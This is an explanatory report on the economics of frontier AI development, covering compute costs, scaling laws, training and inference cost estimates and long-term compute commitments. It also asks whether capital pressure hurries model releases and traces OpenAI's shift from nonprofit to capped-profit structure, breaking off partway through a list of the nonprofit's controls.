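# Capital intensity of frontier AI development and the race to build and deploy general-purpose systems

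## Why frontier AI needs capital, and why that might hurry a release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The developers that train them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others in the United States and China. Their business is capital-intensive, meaning that a developer must invest or commit a lot of money for each dollar of revenue, before that revenue arrives. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027.

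Some of these companies are mission-driven, meaning that their governing documents put a public purpose alongside or above profit. Does the need for so much money make developers release models sooner than they otherwise would? And does it make the mission-driven ones less able to slow down when they see a danger?

### What a developer buys

The largest expense is compute, which means both the computation used to train or run a model and the chips and data centres that supply it. The chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units and Google's tensor processing units, and they need buildings, cooling, networks and a lot of electricity. Daily Sabah lists cloud provider fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's computing costs.

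Developers also pay for staff and data. They collect text, code and images, license some of it, and generate more with existing models, so part of the cost of data is compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculated how two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divided their spending, using the prospectuses they filed before selling shares to the public. Compute accounted for about 57 per cent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and about 62 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Staff accounted for 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai.

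Compute has three main uses:

- **Experiments.** Researchers try out ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release.
- **Final training runs.** A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The final run produces the model that the developer releases.
- **Inference.** The developer runs the finished model to answer users or do tasks. Another word for this is serving.

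Final runs are the best known of the three, but they account for a minority of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The spending also does not guarantee a result. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors a run may last weeks or months and still fail.

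Only inference for paying customers brings in revenue directly. But the same chips can often do all three jobs, and Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer that holds back a model can therefore use at least some of the chips for other work, so waiting costs less than it first appears.

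### Fixed costs and contracts signed years ahead

Large developers' computing costs are mostly fixed in the short run, unlike variable costs, such as the bill for chips rented by the hour, which rise and fall with use. A surge in demand therefore improves their finances quickly, and a fall would worsen them just as quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company told investors its stock of compute had not moved with demand in the period.

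Developers can own their data centres or rent capacity in someone else's. An owner pays up front for buildings and chips that last for years, which is capital expenditure, and accountants spread the cost over the years of use. A renter leaves that spending to the data centre's owner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024. Epoch AI also notes, in a guide to who uses AI chips, that SpaceX builds data centres and rents some of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes an arrangement between owning and renting, in which partners provide the property, the power and the day-to-day running, and the developer leases the computing capacity.

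When a developer rents computing capacity, the provider spends the capital instead, often using borrowed money, and wants the customer to commit for years in exchange. The customer does this through a compute commitment, a contract to buy computing capacity for years, often payable whether or not the customer uses it. Mint's *Explained* describes how the usual minimum works in Anthropic's contract with Amazon: if spending falls below the agreed amount, the customer pays the difference. A developer that promised $10 billion on such terms and used $7 billion of computing would still owe the other $3 billion.

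Headline totals don't show how much the terms vary. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion Anthropic described to the regulator in an earlier, confidential filing was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX's AI subsidiary on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

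Developers sign contracts for compute early because data centres take years to build. Permits and legal challenges delay power connections, and chips and equipment run short; some of the capacity that Anthropic has reserved will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also quotes the company's statement that compute on short-term terms "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year commitments. Developers also bid against richer companies for the same supply. They therefore have to guess how much customers will want a year or more ahead, and they risk turning customers away or paying high last-minute prices if they guess too low, and paying for idle chips if they guess too high.

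Leaving chips idle is expensive because they lose value with time as well as wear. Chipmakers keep releasing processors that do more computation per dollar and per unit of electricity, so an hour on an older chip is worth less each year. Owners also can't save unused hours to sell later. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour on one chip in their estimates. At $2, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year, whether it is training a model, serving customers or sitting idle.

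### Reading a developer's accounts

A developer's net loss can be far larger than its operating loss for the same period. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, while a net loss also includes financing items and revaluations. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. According to The Indian Express, $72.4 billion of the difference was an accounting charge, recorded because financial instruments that can convert into shares had risen in value along with the company. The operating loss is more useful for judging what a developer can afford.

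Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in. It can differ from the company's loss, because pay in shares counts as a cost but uses no cash, and a customer's advance payment brings in cash before it counts as revenue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash flow for those same six months at plus $3.9 billion. Run rate, which developers often announce, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, though it may have booked half that over the past twelve months.

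Many such figures come from prospectuses. In the United States, a prospectus is part of Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that the company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect. Companies usually amend it before then. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. By Muppidi and Hirsch's count in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, 94 of the document's 335 pages deal with risks. Risk factors describe what could happen, so a warning there that safeguards might delay a model is weak evidence that they have delayed one.

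### The argument in three links

The case for thinking that capital hurries releases runs as follows.

1. Better models need more capital.
2. Capital brings fixed payments and investors who expect growth, and both reward early release.
3. A developer with a public mission then finds slowing down costlier.

The claim that better models need more capital draws on scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more compute. The claim fits developers trying to be first better than it fits those who follow. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leading developers could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

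Committing to pay for compute makes it more expensive for a developer to delay a release. The total owed should not affect the decision, because it is due either way, but the developer can no longer save on compute by waiting. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a month to revenue, and serving the extra customers would take $400 million of compute. A developer that rents by the hour would lose $1 billion in revenue for each month it waits but save the $400 million, for a net loss of $600 million. A developer that has already committed to the chips would save nothing and lose the full $1 billion.

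That calculation assumes that the chips would otherwise stand idle. When customers want more computing than a developer has, as Anthropic says they consistently have, the older model keeps the chips busy, and a delay costs the developer only the extra that customers would have paid for the newer one. The pressure to release should be strongest when demand weakens. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. The Indian Express reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and that the company told investors it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers.

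Investors also create pressure to grow. Shareholders, unlike lenders, have no right to repayment and gain only if the company becomes more valuable, so they care more about growth than steadiness. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester predicts that a stock market listing will bring demands for predictable growth and profit. Investors can have influence even without votes. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes and it has no board seat, but it has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set amounts of computing capacity, according to Mint. Those conditions don't cover release dates, but they do favour a company that keeps growing.

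Several developers with a mission have become public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's registration statement describes a duty to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty gives the public benefit no automatic priority. Directors may give up revenue to make a model safer, or they may decide that the loss is too great. The more a month's delay costs shareholders, the harder that decision becomes, even for sincere directors.

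The cost of slowing down also depends on what a developer stops. A pause is a temporary stop to a model's training, internal use or release. A developer that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers, and the loss comes later, when its next model is late. If it pauses a release, it loses sales immediately. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, usually by several developers together. Each then loses fewer customers than it would by slowing down alone, because its rivals slow down too.

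### Other explanations for haste

Competition would push developers to release models quickly even if models were cheap to build and developers had no investors, because a developer that waited would lose customers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep its market if its models stopped improving.

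Public statements about slowing down do not show whether rivalry or the need for capital is hurrying releases. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that global peers agreed. A developer afraid of its rivals would propose a slowdown on that condition, but a developer worried about its payments has the same reason to want everyone else to stop too.

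Founders may also want to move quickly themselves, because they believe the benefits of AI are urgent, think the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, or simply want to be first. Some have the power to act on this. Under the structure in Anthropic's registration statement, its seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Other shareholders cannot easily outvote founders with that much control if they decide to wait, so a hurried release would need an explanation other than shareholder votes.

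Ample capital may instead let a developer delay a release. Muppidi and Hirsch report that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and in investments that it could quickly turn into cash. Its commitments due in the year to September 2027 were $70.7 billion, so it could cover nearly two years of payments at that rate with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A company in that position can hold back a model for some months without missing a payment. Cash reduces the pressure to release, while commitments to suppliers increase it. The amount a developer has raised is therefore a poor guide to that pressure, and a comparison of its cash with the payments due soon is a better one.

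### What evidence would tell them apart

Each explanation leads one to expect something different from the record of testing times, release dates and pauses.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fixed payments and investors | Testing gets shorter after large commitments or before a fundraising, even when no rival has just released a model. Developers with income from another business take longer. |
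| Rivalry | Releases follow closely on rivals' releases, and developers hurry to the same degree however they pay for compute. |
| Founders' own wish for speed | Haste continues with plenty of cash and no rival close behind, and changes when the leadership changes. |
| Capital as freedom to wait | Developers pause more readily, and for longer, when their cash comfortably covers the payments ahead. |

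Rivalry and capital are hard to separate because each reinforces the other. Developers sign large contracts partly because their rivals do, and the contracts then give them another reason to keep up. The most informative cases are those where one changes and the other does not, such as a developer with a rich parent company and strong rivals, or a developer with investors and no product to sell. Epoch AI's guide to chip users counts only five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, which is too few for much statistical analysis.

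Testing time is also an imperfect measure. A developer that spends less time testing may have cut corners, but it may also have built better tools or made only a small change to an existing model. Internal messages and accounts from people involved in the decision can help distinguish these explanations, particularly if they date from before the release and record what the developer would have done with another month.

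## What a frontier model costs to build and to serve

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes from computation. Training occupies thousands of chips for months, and the finished model needs more computation for every answer. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. To estimate the cost of a training run, they divide the number of operations by the speed of a chip to get the chip time needed, then multiply that by the price of chip time.

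### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained a wide range of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or compute. With model size and data well chosen, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each 11 per cent reduction in loss therefore took about ten times as much compute as the one before, which is why spending at the frontier grows by multiples. The curves predict only loss, so a developer has to bet in advance that a lower loss will bring abilities that customers pay for.

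Kaplan and colleagues also explain how to count the operations in a run. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore needs about this many operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any increase in compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

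In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested the idea with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. By the formula above, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

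Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than if the run had been planned to end there. According to Hoffmann's team, this made training on less text look less effective than it was, and contributed to the advice to increase model size faster than the amount of text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the two teams also counted parameters differently, with Kaplan's leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position and Hoffmann's including them.

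Chinchilla was also cheaper to serve. Producing a token takes only two operations per parameter, so a model a quarter of the size needs about a quarter of the compute. Serving a model uses as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, which for Chinchilla would be 4.2 trillion. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, Chinchilla would reach 4.2 trillion in six weeks. A developer with so many users can save money by training a smaller model on much more text than Hoffmann's team recommended, because the extra training costs less than it saves on serving.

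### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers now follow pre-training with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

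Generating the attempts makes reinforcement learning expensive. A model can process many tokens of training text at once, but it has to write an attempt one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about the true figure. If chips reach 25 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, each useful operation costs two and a half times as much in reinforcement learning.

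Outsiders also do not know how much of this work developers do. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, Epoch AI assumed a range of 1 to 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. The results justified further spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on an index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

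Progress of this kind does not always need a bigger final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Using more compute for training would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose not to because of strong market pressures. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, and "market pressures" could mean rivals, investors or both. If the inference is right, OpenAI released GPT-5 sooner by accepting a weaker model than more training compute would have produced.

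Longer reasoning also makes a model more expensive to serve. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a question that an older model of the same size answered in 500 tokens, it does at least 20 times as many operations. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may write far more.

### From operations to dollars

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs in three ways. Their preferred method charges a training run for the value that its chips lose while it is using them, which the researchers put at about 32 per cent a year. The formula is:

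Hardware cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The last number is the hours in a year. If a chip with its share of the server and network is worth $40,000, it loses about $12,900 of that value in a year, or $1.47 an hour. A run that uses a million chip-hours costs $1.47 million in hardware.

The researchers add the cost of energy, which they calculate by multiplying the price of electricity by the chip's maximum power, the average share of that power it draws, the chip-hours, and a factor for cooling and other losses in the data centre.

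A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. Its estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The third method covers the cost of a model's whole development, including experiments and staff. The researchers applied it to GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For staff costs, they counted the contributors on each model's paper, estimated how much of their time each had spent on the model, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including shares. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, computing hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

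For GPT-4, the first method gave $40 million for hardware and energy. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, but the chips were still useful when the run ended, so the $40 million is the better guide to what the model cost. OpenAI or its cloud provider needed capital closer to $800 million before the run could start, which is why a developer with modest training costs may still need a rich partner.

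The study covered 41 models, up to the end of 2023, that were among the most compute-intensive of their time. Training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and the study projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

More recent estimates of cost growth disagree. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's trends page estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5 times. Better chips account for most of the difference, since computing performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose only about tenfold between March 2023, when that run was GPT-4, and July 2026. At 3.5 times a year, a tenfold rise would have taken less than two years. The cost of the most expensive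 runs may have grown more slowly than the cost of those ranked below them, or the database may be missing the newest runs, since it has cost estimates for only some models.

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate, they would then need more chips at once, which would require more capital upfront.

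### A worked example

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is the one for Grok 4, a model from xAI, now SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for this kind of work. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak, and costs $2 an hour.

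1. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ operations by 4 × 10¹⁴ a second gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.
2. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 350 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $700 million.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 145 days to finish it.

Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at $490 million. It reached the same figure in two ways, from rental prices and from the falling value of the chips plus the cost of power. The gap arises because the worked example is based on about 100 million more chip-hours than the 246 million Epoch AI uses. Both estimates work out at about $2 per chip-hour.

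Epoch AI estimated those hours from xAI's disclosures about its previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up since. If Epoch AI's figures for hours and operations are both right, each chip delivered about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 57 per cent of its peak. That is well above the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements were often vague.

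| Useful operations per second, per chip | Share of peak speed | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 25% | 556 million | $1.1 billion |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 347 million | $690 million |
| 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 57% | 248 million | $500 million |

An estimate of a training run's cost can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when the number of operations is right. Power matters much less. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at its assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

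### Experiments and the rest of the research bill

None of the figures for Grok 4 include experiments, failed runs or salaries. The best evidence of how much such figures leave out is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each model's final training run separately.

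| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Approximate spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the half-billion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $350 million.

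The totals come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. They also measure spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments account for a smaller share of the useful arithmetic than of the cost.

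The cost of a model depends on how much research is counted towards it. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run in total. Applied to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, that range gives $590 million to $2 billion. OpenAI's company-wide ratio in 2024 was about ten to one, which would give nearly $5 billion. The higher figure includes basic research and models that the company never released, some of which will help later models. A developer that cancelled one model would save an amount closer to the lower range, but to stay in business it must earn an amount closer to the higher figure from each model.

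Inference has since taken a larger share. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) put the company's total research and development costs for that year at about $19 billion. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in the same year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

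By the end of 2025, a single run on the scale of Grok 4 was small next to a leading developer's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then had the use of chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which could have supplied the 246 million chip-hours for such a run in about six days if all of them had been available. In practice OpenAI needed most of them for experiments and customers, but the comparison shows that any one final run accounts for little of a developer's compute spending.

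### The cost of a gigawatt

Because power limits how many chips a data centre can hold, the industry measures large sites in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre in the United States at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI converts this to an annual cost by spreading the purchase cost over the life of the equipment and adding a return on the money invested. The annual charge is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and 13 per cent for buildings, which last longer. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost an owner about $16 billion a year, before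 any profit for the cloud provider.

Nearly nine-tenths of the $8.5 billion pays for things the owner has already bought. Electricity comes to about $600 million at the price and usage Epoch AI assumes. An owner who switched off the chips for a month would save around $50 million in electricity but still bear more than $600 million in other costs. This is the main physical reason stopping saves a developer so little.

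The annual cost of a gigawatt depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Nobody yet knows which lifespan is closer for the newest chips.

Other estimates of the purchase cost run from $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein, a research firm, calculated about $35 billion, while Nvidia had told investors $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably assuming later, more expensive chips. Estimates also depend on where the gigawatt is measured. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers, but about $30 billion for each gigawatt that the whole site draws, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power.

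### How serving costs grow with use

A developer pays for a final training run once but for inference every time someone uses the model. A simple estimate of inference cost uses the number of parameters the model uses for each token, the useful speed of the chip and its hourly price. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, which makes them cheaper to run than models of the same size that use all of them.

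A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 200 billion operations per token. If a chip delivers 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while serving the model, about a tenth of an H100's peak, it produces 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost $1.11. A 1,000-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent, and an agent's task that takes two million tokens costs more than $2.

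OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI. If each of them asked this model for ten 1,000-token answers a day, the compute would cost about $4 billion a year. If reasoning made every answer five times longer, it would cost $20 billion a year, even if the number of users and the model's size stayed the same.

Revenue can more than cover the cost of serving a model. In the 2025 figures that Epoch AI used, Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference. Growth in use can strain a developer's cash and its supply of chips, but a developer that charges more than its cost per token earns more as use rises. Research, by contrast, has to be paid for out of that margin or with investors' money, and the developer must decide how much to spend before it knows how well the next model will sell.

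Training and inference can also substitute for each other. A developer can spend more on training to get a good answer in fewer tokens, or let a less thoroughly trained model reason for longer. Epoch AI argues that when this trade is possible, developers should spend comparable amounts on training and inference. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is consistent with that, although a surge in demand would have produced the same result.

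### Will efficiency end the problem?

These costs could soon fall sharply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is falling rapidly as chips and software become more efficient, and Epoch AI expects that what only the best models can do today will probably be widely available in less than a year.

Several improvements contribute. Developers find better training methods, as Hoffmann's team did when it used the same compute to train a better model a quarter of the size. Chips do more per dollar. Software and memory also improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

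These gains help followers most, because a company content to match last year's best model can expect its costs to drop quickly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also notes that developers with less compute try to make up for it by being more efficient, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks.

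Frontier developers use the same gains to build better models. Each year, training compute has grown fivefold while chip performance per dollar has risen by about half, so the largest runs have become more expensive. Better training methods don't reverse this on their own, because getting more from each operation gives a developer more reason to buy operations. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its final training run was smaller than its predecessor's, but OpenAI's spending on research compute was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

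Serving has followed the same pattern. Axios describes it as a case of Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. If the cost of a token falls tenfold over two years while use grows tenfold each year, the bill at the end is ten times larger. Such growth in use is plausible. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate, in an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though they describe the work as informal and the comparison as difficult.

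The objection would hold if customers stopped caring about better models. Developers could then stop most of their research, serve a fixed model more cheaply each year, and borrow far less. But one developer could not safely do this while its rivals kept improving their models.

Falling prices may add to the pressure to release. If rivals cut the price of a given quality of answer tenfold over two years, or about 9 per cent a month, that price falls by about a quarter during a three-month delay. The newest models have few close substitutes, so their prices may hold up for longer, but developers can charge extra for them only for a short period, and a delay uses up part of it.

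Total spending is still rising, with no sign yet that efficiency is reducing the need for capital. The largest cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, spent $156.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI's June summary gave an expected total of more than $1 trillion for 2027. These totals overstate what it costs to stay at the frontier, because part of the spending serves other companies and other uses of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

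In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The developers that rent from them are smaller businesses with plans on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes infrastructure plans costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the developers' profits and possibly beyond what they could raise themselves. Its case study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which means that developers can still find others willing to pay for the data centres.

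## OpenAI from 2015 to 2025: changing a nonprofit to raise money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research group funded by donations. Ten years later it was a company worth about $500 billion, and the nonprofit held about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI's leaders changed its legal structure in 2019 and again in 2025, and both times they said it could not raise enough money under the existing one.

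### Donations and a charter

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance artificial intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Fortune (2015) listed Amazon's cloud business and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the backers. None of the backers received shares, and the nonprofit's board did not answer to investors.

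Much less than the pledged $1 billion seems to have arrived. In a later account of its history, OpenAI (2024) lists $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave $50 million or more each. That makes about $240 million, or a quarter of the pledge. It was enough for the original plan, because the founders thought progress depended more on good researchers with good ideas than on large computing clusters.

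OpenAI set out its principles in 2018 in a short document called the Charter. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

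The promise is hard to enforce. OpenAI would be the judge of whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and that it will need substantial resources. Staying at the frontier requires investors, who could lose their money if OpenAI stops competing. OpenAI's leaders saw this problem early, and said in 2019 that they would merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors received nothing.

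Outsiders don't know how firmly OpenAI still holds to the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company would no longer step aside. But five months later Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by legal advocacy groups to monitor the restructuring, found that the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise. It also noted that OpenAI had given little sign of how it now regarded the obligation.

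### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that better models would need ever more compute, and they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. That was more than 70 times the cash donors had given. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI could not offer investors a return or pay staff in equity the way technology companies do.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times. That round raised over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion in total before reaching their caps.

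OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in single digits by then.

The nonprofit kept a lot of control on paper:

- Its board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to the Charter.
- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.
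- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time.
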